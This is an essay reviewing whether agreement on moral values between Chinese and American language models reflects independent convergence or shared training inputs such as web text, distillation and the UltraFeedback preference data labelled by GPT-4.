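# Whether Chinese and American language models are independent enough to test value convergence

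## What agreement between Chinese and American models could show

Large language models generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Most of the leading models come from American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, or Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot. When people ask these models about moral questions such as abortion, punishment and family duty, the answers tend to favor some positions over others. Researchers measure these tendencies with the questionnaires and forced choices that psychologists give to people.

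Several such studies have compared models developed in China (the Chinese bloc) with models developed in America (the American bloc) and found value agreement, meaning that models from both blocs express similar values when tested in the same way. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two moral surveys more like American people than like Chinese people. This is odd on its face, because the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, and the companies in the two blocs are rivals working under different laws and largely in different languages.

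If Chinese and American developers had little to do with each other and still produced models with similar values, one might infer that the values probably come from something general about capable models rather than from who built them. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study of the preferences about schooling that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 expresses, says that similar preferences in models with different training procedures or training texts would suggest that the preferences emerge from general properties of language-model training.

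Agreement between Chinese and American models is independent convergence only if it would have arisen without either developer drawing on the other's work or on a common source of values. The two groups of models clearly share some of the web text they train on. They may also share other inputs to their development, including preference data, the outputs of American models, model designs, alignment methods, benchmarks, and researchers, but the extent of this sharing is less clear. Whether a shared input matters depends on which stages of development shape a model's values.

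### Where values enter a model

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The resulting base model will continue a sermon, a court ruling or a forum quarrel in the style of the original. It has learned the moral views in such texts along with the grammar, though nobody selected those views one by one.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a consistent manner. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to sample instructions. Developers then use a preference dataset, which contains alternative answers to the same prompts, marked to show which is better. Many developers use this dataset to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring ones. Other methods adjust the assistant directly on the marked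 pairs. Values can enter through the example responses, the people or programs that mark the answers, and the instructions those markers follow.

The arithmetic of the last step shows why the earlier ones still matter. In the standard theory, the probability that the finished model gives answer y to prompt x is

finished(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

where "base" is the model before this step, r is the reward model's score and β sets how hard the reward pulls. Suppose the starting model gives one answer nine times in ten and its opposite once in ten, and the reward term favours the opposite answer by three to one. The finished model still gives the original answer three times in four.

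Reward models can also carry over values from pretraining, because developers normally build them from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored versions of "Freedom". The researchers found the same split in the underlying pretrained models. They then trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, and the gap shrank early in training but did not close. It took roughly 100,000 labeled preference pairs to bring the Gemma and Llama versions close together on this one dimension of value.

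In that work, reward models trained on the same preference dataset could still differ in their values because they were built on different starting models. These differences did not separate Chinese models from American ones. Reward models built on Gemma and Llama differed from each other, although both starting models are American, and those built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards love, friendship and family even more strongly than the Gemma ones.

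Fine-tuning examples can have a stronger effect. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Qwen families on one of two public datasets and tracked during training whether their answers on topics such as immigration were supportive, neutral or opposed. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. The other, Alpaca, is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and left the probability of a neutral one almost unchanged. A small Qwen model showed the same pattern. Further training on two widely used preference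 datasets changed the models' stances little, which the researchers attribute to the better and worse answers in those datasets differing mostly in tone and length and seldom in the position taken.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Christian and colleagues measured how reward models rank single words, while Bhatia and colleagues measured positions in full answers and deliberately left pretraining out of their study. Fine-tuning may also often bring out what a base model already contains. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, but before any preference data is used, a model's repeated answers to one prompt already read like paraphrases of each other. It leaves open whether the fine-tuning data created this sameness or whether it was already there from pretraining. For now it is safest to assume that values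 can enter at every stage of training, in amounts that vary with the data.

### Four explanations of agreement

Two witnesses tell the police that a robber had a scar. If they stood on different corners and have never spoken, each statement supports the other. If both had read about the scar in the newspaper, or one had heard about it from the other, the second statement adds almost nothing to the first. If an officer showed each of them a single photograph, of a man with a scar, and asked whether this was the robber, their agreement may be due more to the officer's prompting than to anything they saw.

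People are bad at making these distinctions. In *Any consensus will do*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) had 240 adults read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that cited the same expert, and both also read one pessimistic article. A comparison group read one article on each side. Compared with that group, readers' confidence in the optimistic view was 15 points higher out of 100 when four experts were cited, and 13 points higher when one expert was cited four times. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Readers could mostly pick out afterwards which experts the articles had cited, so inattention does not explain the result. In the later experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, the effect appeared even in people who had just said that agreement among separate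 sources deserves more belief.

If capable Chinese and American models converged on the same values independently, something other than shared materials would have to be pushing them towards those values, perhaps the demands of being useful to people or the structure of moral reasoning. This convergence would be an important discovery, but it would not show that the values are right. Jury theorems describe mathematically when many judges are more likely to be right than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) restricts them to questions with a correct answer and notes that it is controversial whether values and preferences can be correct.

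The newspaper stands for any source the two blocs may share, such as training texts, a preference dataset or a published recipe. A common source can produce agreement that looks much like independent convergence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used thousands of forced choices to work out how strongly different models favour various states of the world, and found that the rankings grow more alike as the models get more capable. This would be expected if capability itself drew models towards certain values, but the researchers suspect the cause is overlapping pretraining data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that models that fitted the same distribution of text perfectly would all be the same model. Better models fit their text more closely, so a common source would also make agreement rise with capability.

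Two models can also agree because one directly copied the other, mainly through distillation, in which developers train a student model on the outputs or judgements of a teacher model. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek distilled GPT models, and Haslett and colleagues list distillation among the possible causes of their result. They also recognise that it cannot be a full explanation, because it doesn't explain where the teacher got its values. Direct copying can overlap with having a common source. When a Qwen model and a Llama model both train on WildChat, they share a source, and each is also copying GPT-3.5.

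The remaining explanation is that the agreement is an artefact of the test. The survey study required models to answer with only a number, so they couldn't say "it depends", and it left models that refused some items out of part of the analysis. It also used only 19 ethical items from one of the surveys, partly because that survey's Chinese data had gaps on subjects such as security and political regimes, where one might most expect Chinese and American models to differ. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) gave Chinese and American models debating motions in their own languages and found differences much like those between the two populations. On unpaid internships, for example, the American models saw unequal treatment, while the Chinese models accepted the hierarchy. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that Chinese and other models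 made nearly identical choices in everyday scenarios, but that the values a model declared in a questionnaire only weakly matched those its choices revealed. Agreement on a questionnaire may therefore show only that the models answer questionnaires in similar ways.

These explanations can all be true, for different questions or for the same one. For example, a Chinese and an American model might agree about honesty because any useful assistant needs to be honest, and about corporal punishment because both learned from the same English-language texts.

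### Independence is relative to a question

Independence is a matter of degree, and whether two developers were in contact does not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a version of the opposite view a tempting mistake. Voters who never influence one another can still make the same errors because they saw the same evidence, think in the same concepts, use the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. Such common causes usually make their judgements more alike than they would be by chance.

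Researchers who call models "independently trained" tend to mean that the models differ in design, training goals and ways of selecting data, though the data may still come from the same sources. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares the internal structure of different models, states this convention explicitly and adds that complete independence of training data is unattainable at present scale. This standard may be adequate for some purposes, but it is too weak to support a claim about the origin of values.

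The same agreement can even support the opposite conclusion. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) examined how four model families describe the world's writing systems and found that they share a pattern of errors. It says the families differ in nearly every respect except that they all learn from the same global web, so it treats the shared errors as its strongest evidence of a bias in the web. Someone arguing for independent convergence would point to the same differences and conclude that the agreement cannot come from how developers made the models. Choosing between the two readings requires judging which of the remaining common factors could have produced the pattern.

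Whether two models are independent has to be judged question by question. Nearly all the models at issue are transformers, a type of neural network whose design specifies how information from different parts of a text is combined. That design contains no view on euthanasia, so two models with identical designs can still be independent on that subject, provided their texts, examples and preference data came from different sources. The same two models might not be independent in which long sums they get wrong, because the shared design might affect those errors. Similarly, training two models on the same set of marked mathematics solutions would make them much less independent in how they lay out a proof, but would hardly affect their independence on divorce.

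Some inputs affect answers to only a narrow range of questions. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence models' answers about China. American models are affected too, as researchers found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Agreement between Chinese and American models about Chinese politics could therefore have a Chinese source, while their agreement about casual sex could have an American source or no particular one.

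### Three questions about any shared input

A shared input can count against independent convergence only if Chinese and American developers both used it, it can carry values, and models built with it agree more than models built without it.

Establishing that a model used a particular input is often difficult. Haslett and colleagues note that even companies that present themselves as open, such as Meta and DeepSeek, do not disclose their training data. It also matters which models used the input, and at what stage. If one laboratory tried a dataset on a small research model, that provides little evidence about the product that another company put through a moral survey.

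Experiments can show whether an input can carry values, which depends on its content and on training. The WildChat and Alpaca runs show that ordinary instruction data can, although the people who assembled those datasets mainly wanted general helpfulness. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites further work in which student models took on traits of the models that generated their data, and in which models acquired preferences from a generic preference dataset. Inputs of the same type can also differ in how much they can influence values. For example, preference pairs that differ only in tone and length can do little to shape a model's views on immigration.

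The last check is the hardest, and the one where a plausible story is most easily mistaken for a finding. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle holds that when two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) retells his example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. With the entry's illustrative numbers, the chance that they had tainted food on a night when both are ill is about 88%, so even when a common cause is known, some cases are due to coincidence or something else.

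For language models, the best evidence comes from changing one input and keeping the rest fixed, as Christian and colleagues did with the starting model and Bhatia and colleagues did with the fine-tuning data. Nobody outside the companies can do this with DeepSeek's or OpenAI's flagship models. Outside researchers can instead compare models that had the input with similar models that did not, and check whether the agreement is on subjects the input covers. If Chinese and American models agree just as closely on subjects that a shared dataset doesn't cover, the dataset probably didn't cause their agreement.

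## Agreement found in moral surveys and preference tests

### Twenty models and two moral surveys

Haslett and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of Chinese and American models with Chinese and American people. Their twenty models included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 from China and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 from America. Large numbers of people had already answered both moral surveys the study used.

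The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Six statements cover each of six areas of morality: care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers took 19 questions from the World Values Survey on how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

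The researchers gave each model both surveys in English and in Chinese, with instructions that described it as Chinese, described it as American, or didn't mention nationality. They repeated each of the six combinations of language and description 20 times and averaged the answers. Their human data came from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents for the first survey, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents for the second.

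To compare a model with a person, they first standardised each set of answers to remove the effect of a habit of giving high ratings, leaving only the relative weight of the items. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 1 when the answers rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For answers standardised this way, it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

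On the World Values Survey, the models were on average .30 less similar to Chinese respondents than to American ones, even though the researchers compared Chinese respondents with the models' Chinese-language answers. This gap was only .03 narrower for Chinese models than for American ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap was about .175, and there was no evidence that it differed between Chinese and American models.

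Asking a model in Chinese, or telling it that it was Chinese, brought its answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese people. The table gives Haslett and colleagues' figures for how much more similar a model was to a respondent when each feature matched the respondent's nationality.

| Feature that matches the respondent | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
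| Language of the survey | .017 | .042 |
| Persona | .014 | .038 |
| Country of the model's developer | .004 | .008 |

The researchers left out one area of morality at a time to see which ones made the models lean towards Americans. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap narrowed only when they removed the care items, by .056, or about a third. American respondents and the models both rated care highest, while Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. The effect was similar for models from both blocs. The researchers suggest that this comes partly from training models to be harmless, since care includes avoiding harm. If so, much of the lean may reflect what developers want from an assistant, which happens to resemble how Americans answer. On loyalty and authority, the models' answers were unlike those of people from either country.

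On the World Values Survey, the models' lean toward American answers came mainly from four questions. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable. Leaving out any one of these questions narrowed the gap by at most a tenth. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were on average slightly more permissive than the American models, though one would expect the reverse if each group had taken on its own country's views.

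These results measure how closely each model resembles people, which is weaker evidence of how closely the models resemble one another. The average correlation between a model and a person on the World Values Survey was .43, and two models that each correlate at .43 with the same person could have any correlation with each other from −.63 to 1. The results for single items narrow this range, because both blocs rated care highly, but they don't show how closely any particular Chinese model agrees with any particular American one.

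The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also complicates the comparison with humans, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Americans may follow a common pattern more consistently, so that any averaged set of answers fits them better, including a model's answers averaged over 20 runs. The researchers checked whether this could explain their result and found that the lean toward Americans was much stronger in all 20 models than in the Chinese average. The World Values Survey does not have this problem.

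The main analysis of the World Values Survey excluded Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 because of refusals, which left seven American and eight Chinese models. Models refused some questions in all 20 runs, including whether abortion is justifiable. Fewer models refused when given a persona, and the results for individual questions were then the same.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The newest models in the study date from the middle of 2025, and GPT-4 and Baichuan2 were old even then. Nobody seems to have repeated the two surveys on models from 2026.

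### Comparing the models with one another

*Knowing But Not Doing* directly compared five models from each bloc. It turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions that expressed different values, such as security, benevolence or achievement. It then counted how often each model chose each of ten values and correlated these totals between models. Every pair of models, within and across blocs, correlated at .99 or above. Correlations between pairs of American participants ranged from −.79 to .98.

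The contrast is smaller than it looks. Two models can choose differently on many single questions and end up with the same ten totals. Each person answered only about 110 questions, so chance affects the human totals far more than the models'. The average of the 47 American participants also correlated at .99 with the average of the models. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the possible actions, and some of these may have been better advice that most people and models would pick. The study had no Chinese participants, so one can't tell whether the models share the preferences of one culture or of nearly everyone.

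For *Divergence or Fusion?*, a poster at the AAAI 2026 conference, Ma, Tong and colleagues asked 11 Chinese and 9 American models to rank 25 values in five groups: practical (such as helpfulness), epistemic (accuracy), protective (preventing harm), social (empathy) and personal (emotional expression). Protective and epistemic values generally ranked highest and personal values lowest. The average ranks of the five groups did not differ significantly between Chinese and American models, and grouping the models by similarity produced four clusters of mixed nationality. The researchers conclude that the values of language models are "engineered, not cultural".

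With only 20 models, however, a difference between the blocs would have to be fairly large to reach statistical significance. The models also fall into four clusters, so they do not all share one ranking. And the list is mostly about an assistant's work, where a Chinese and an American company can both want an accurate, harmless product while disagreeing about family, religion and the state.

Mazeika and colleagues tested a much wider range of preferences, and theirs is the result that advocates of convergence can use most directly. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which one the model would prefer. From the choices they estimated a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome, so that

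P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. This gave each model a list of 500 utilities. It is these lists that grow more alike with capability, which the researchers measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The spread of utilities among models with neighbouring scores also fell as the scores rose. They call this utility convergence and report that it holds across different classes of model, but they do not compare the Chinese bloc with the American one.

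Part of the rise may come from measurement. The same study found that weaker models choose less consistently, and inconsistent choices lower the measured correlation between models. If two models' true rankings correlate at .9 but only half the variation in each measured ranking is stable, the measured correlation will be about .45. If 95% is stable, it will be about .86, although the underlying values are no more alike. An advocate of convergence could reply that a weak model that chooses mostly at random has no settled ranking to uncover. In that case, the similarity between the rankings that models do acquire would still need an explanation.

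*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial update. It tested 20 models from ten providers, the most capable being GPT-5.4, and made them carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose between ten kinds of question, the rankings of any two models typically correlated at about .79. All 20 tended to avoid making ethical judgements and recommending products. Agreement was weaker for work tasks from nine industries, with correlations of around .5 to .6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement.

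On the work tasks, strong models tended to resemble other strong models, and weak models other weak ones. If the weak models were only choosing at random, they would not resemble each other. Capability, or something that goes with it, therefore seems to affect what models prefer. Models of similar capability are often similar in age too, so they may have learned from similar data. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences, such as the general dislike of real-estate work, have no obvious root in training objectives. The texts the models learned from remain a possible source. The study measured preferences over tasks, which may be weak evidence about moral values.

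*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same method of estimating utilities to seven recent models, six of them Chinese, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Across religions, animals, countries and policies, a single ranking for each model and subject predicted an average of about 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Recent Chinese models thus have preferences as orderly as those of GPT-5.4-mini, the one American model in the group. These figures do not compare the models' rankings, so they do not show whether the models prefer the same things.

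### Studies that found differences

By contrast, an early study by Xuelin Liu and colleagues in 2024 found that the American models GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist values. Haslett and colleagues point out that the study's only human participants were 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers used as a stand-in for Westerners.

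Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a 40-item values questionnaire to DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. All three rated the welfare of others and universal principles such as justice highest, but DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two did. This difference may come mainly from how the models describe themselves, although it also fits the common picture of a collectivist culture. DeepSeek's explanations described it as an AI with no personal goals or ambitions, whereas Gemini's treated doing its job well as a kind of success. By the same reasoning, two models that give identical answers may only share a way of describing themselves.

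The debating motions in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* avoid this difficulty because they don't ask a model to describe itself. But for the main comparison, the researchers kept only the statements on which the Chinese and American models disagreed. This guaranteed a difference, so the comparison could show only its direction. When they used all the relevant statements, Qwen still fitted the Chinese profile, but DeepSeek rejected hierarchy about as strongly as the American models did and favoured enjoying life more than any of the other three models. The study had only two models per country, so one company's choices could decide the result.

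*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, reports a broader contrast between Western models, which consistently put "Autonomy" first, and Chinese models, which favoured "Harmony". Kan, He and colleagues attribute this to both pretraining and human feedback. The finding is hard to reconcile with the mixed clusters of Ma and colleagues, unless models agree about an assistant's duties but disagree about how people should live together.

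Other differences appear only in some languages and on some subjects. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. In Mandarin, DeepSeek judged behaviour in dilemmas about institutions more strictly than the American models did, with an average acceptability rating of 2.36 against 2.84, but judged behaviour in personal dilemmas more leniently, at 2.12 against 1.79. In English, the gap on institutions was about half as large. A second study, with other dilemmas and model versions, again found DeepSeek stricter on institutions in Mandarin, but its leniency on personal dilemmas had mostly disappeared. The researchers think moderation of particular content in Mandarin training explains these results better than a general Chinese outlook does.

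In foreign policy, even the direction of the difference depends on the test. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score economic and security policies, varying only which power endorsed them. GPT-5 gave policies an average approval of 80.5 when the United States endorsed them and 66.6 when China did. Claude Sonnet's averages were 72.0 and 54.5. Gemini also gave lower scores to policies endorsed by China or Russia, and DeepSeek was the only clear exception.

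*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with countries' voting in the United Nations and found very different results. For the twenty-first century, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia on one measure and to China on another, and of the five permanent members of the Security Council they were least like the United States. DeepSeek was closest to France. The American and Chinese models differ, but their positions do not follow their developers' nationality. American models can rate a policy lower because China endorses it, yet still take positions closer to China's than to America's when no endorsement is mentioned.

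Models' preferences also depend on the setting in which a question is asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, make choices either with no task attached or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences across subjects stayed stable, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of about 2.5. All five models leaned more towards rich countries when they had no task and more towards poor ones when writing a video script. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions without a task, so they measured agreement in only one of the situations in which people use these models.

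### The case for independent convergence

People who believe that capable models converge on their own can cite the agreement between rival companies' models and its apparent growth with capability. If better models were merely better at absorbing whatever their makers trained them on, one might expect Chinese models to become more distinctively Chinese as they improved.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a possible explanation for this agreement. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggest that all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. On this view, two models can agree without sharing any data, because their data describe the same world. Mazeika and colleagues draw a parallel with values, suggesting that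 if models' descriptions of the world converge as the models grow, their evaluations of it might too.

More recent work has narrowed the hypothesis. Researchers compare two networks by feeding both the same n items and checking whether the networks arrange them alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common measures of the whole arrangement give even unrelated networks a score above zero. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in which a network represents each item. Larger networks usually have more dimensions, so chance alone makes them look more alike. Many researchers also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which inflates the scores of deep networks because they offer more pairs to choose from.

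The correction is to shuffle the items of one network many times, so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, and recompute the score each time. Only similarity beyond what shuffling produces counts. After this correction, the growing similarity of whole arrangements largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours (which few items lie closest to a given one) remained. Chance contributes little to this agreement, because the expected overlap of unrelated networks is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the criteria of similarity. The original hypothesis claims agreement at the top of this ranking, but the evidence for it is overlap of neighbours, which is near the bottom.

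Capable models seem to agree on which things are alike, but that is less than sharing a picture of reality. Even if they shared one, their values could differ, just as a doctor and a poisoner can know the same pharmacology. Something more is needed to get from understanding people accurately to caring what happens to them, and advocates of convergence usually appeal to reflection or cooperation.

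*Value alignment without moral training preliminary evidence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that reflection could give an AI system grounds for taking a creature's interests into account without any training in morality. A weak system that learns that a creature will suffer may treat this as one more fact, like the fact that a rock will move. A more capable system can follow causes and effects further, and might infer that whatever gives the creature interests also matters for things the system already has reason to care about, such as cooperation.

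*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls cooperation "a convergent attractor in complex adaptive systems", meaning a state that such systems tend to reach from many different starting points. Agents that deceive and harm each other lose the benefits of working together. If this holds generally, honesty, fairness and concern for others solve a problem every society faces, and a model could learn them equally well from Chinese or American experience. The findings partly fit this, since both blocs rate care highly and rank preventing harm and being accurate near the top.

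The same essay also predicts that AI systems descended from language models will carry the deep structure of human values. That may be true, but the agreement would then come from human writing. It would count as convergence across cultures only if Chinese and English texts independently led models to the same values, but Chinese and American models are trained on overlapping texts.

Cooperation may also leave a lot of room for variety. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) uses the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet selection has produced great diversity among them rather than a single winning kind. Readers of the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, disagreed about what this means for human values. One thought that evolution could have given intelligent social animals very different drives from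 ours. Another replied that our drives help keep cooperation stable, but agreed that they could take various forms.

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is not convincing evidence that they share the same basic values, and that only very limited kinds of convergence are likely. Health and money are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having quite different ultimate goals. Two models that both favour health and honesty might likewise disagree on questions that such all-purpose goods don't settle.

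The existing tests are poorly suited to detecting whether reflection makes models' values converge. Haslett and colleagues required models to answer with only a number, and Mazeika and colleagues with only a single letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. A better test would ask the same moral questions with and without extended reasoning, and check whether reasoning brings the Chinese and American models' answers closer together. It would also need models trained on different materials, since two models may reason alike because they learned to reason from the same examples.

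If the demands of cooperation were the main cause of agreement, the models should agree most on matters that any group has to settle, such as honesty and violence, and less on matters where stable societies differ. Yet both blocs' models lean towards American opinion on casual sex and homosexuality, among other questions. An advocate of convergence can answer that reflection favours tolerance there too, and may be right, but a large body of English-language text in both blocs' training data would lead to the same agreement.

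## UltraFeedback and preference data labelled by AI

If Chinese and American developers train on the same judgements about which answers are good, their models may agree because of those judgements. This sharing is easiest to look for in open preference datasets, because anyone can read them and some developers report which ones they used. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of the most widely used. Most of the researchers worked in China, at Tsinghua University, Tencent and other institutions, and Chinese state science programmes funded the work. Large companies already trained their assistants on preference data, but developers of open models had little of it, and paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the answers instead.

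### From GPT-4's ratings to a changed model

UltraFeedback uses 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online. Others were instructions written by AI, standard language tasks, and questions that invite a false answer.

For each prompt, UltraFeedback drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each. Ten of the 17 were versions of Meta's Llama, and the others included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. None started from a base model pretrained in China. To vary the answers, it also gave each model a principle to follow, and GPT-4 had written most of these principles.

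GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness meant getting the facts right, and honesty meant admitting uncertainty. UltraFeedback told GPT-4 what each score meant, showed it all four answers together so that it would apply one standard, and required a reason for each rating.

Suppose someone writes that their father wants them to quit their job and move home to care for him, and asks what to do. This invented example shows how GPT-4 might rate four answers.

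| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

Most developers use a simplified version of the dataset, with one pair of answers per prompt. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, the answer with the highest score becomes "chosen", and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes "rejected". Here A is chosen, and C might be rejected.

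A reward model learns from this pair by reducing the loss

L = −log σ( r(A) − r(C) − m )

where r is the reward model's score, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is a margin between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap in GPT-4's ratings. The averages differ by 1.5 out of a possible 4, so m could be 0.375. If the reward model starts by scoring A and C equally, the loss is about 0.90. Once it scores A higher by 1.5, the loss is about 0.28.

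With β set to 1 in the formula given earlier, training the assistant on these scores multiplies the odds of A over C by about 4.5, because A's score is 1.5 higher. An assistant that was equally likely to give either answer before training would now give A in 82% of the cases where it gives one of the two.

What the assistant learns from the pair depends on why GPT-4 preferred A. If A weighs the father's needs against the writer's own plans, and C insists that a good child goes home, the assistant learns a view of family duty. It learns almost nothing about families if both answers give the same advice and A is only more detailed.

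Chinese researchers built this dataset and influenced its values by choosing the four qualities, setting the rating standards and deliberately adding no conversations about safety. But GPT-4, an American model, made the judgements, such as which piece of family advice was more helpful. Sorting shared inputs by the nationality of their makers would therefore be misleading here.

However, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. For ordinary requests, human raters might therefore have produced a dataset with much the same preferences. Two models trained on UltraFeedback would still have a common source, but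 that source would be less distinctively American than GPT-4's role suggests.

### Who used which data

Developers in both countries trained on UltraFeedback. In the West, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the paired version for its assistant Zephyr. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used the dataset for Tülu 2, according to *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that Hugging Face tried several public preference datasets for a later small model, found UltraFeedback the most consistently effective, and used it in the last stage of training.

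*MiniCPM* (2024) lists UltraFeedback as the main preference dataset for a small assistant, supplemented with private data for code and mathematics. MiniCPM comes from Tsinghua and the company ModelBest, which both had researchers on the UltraFeedback project, so its use of the dataset is weaker evidence of wide adoption by Chinese developers than use by an unconnected company would be.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models on three open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. They also report using WorldPM, their general preference model, in Qwen's internal training. But the UltraFeedback runs were experiments, and they don't establish that any released Qwen assistant learned from the dataset.

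Another of the three datasets was HelpSteer2, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Trained human annotators rated its answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Kunlun, combined HelpSteer2 with other public data to make 81,973 preference pairs. About 73% of these pairs contain answers written by Llama models and ranked by ArmoRM, an open reward model also based on Llama. ArmoRM's documentation lists UltraFeedback's four qualities among those it learned to score. GPT-4's judgements therefore influenced Kunlun's collection indirectly through ArmoRM, and GPT-4 also labelled about 8,500 of the pairs directly.

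Kunlun built its first reward models on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes later ones built on Qwen and Llama. The company has released the models and the original collection, which several research groups have used. An American developer who uses one of these reward models is using a Chinese product, but many of the judgements it was trained on come from American models and annotators.

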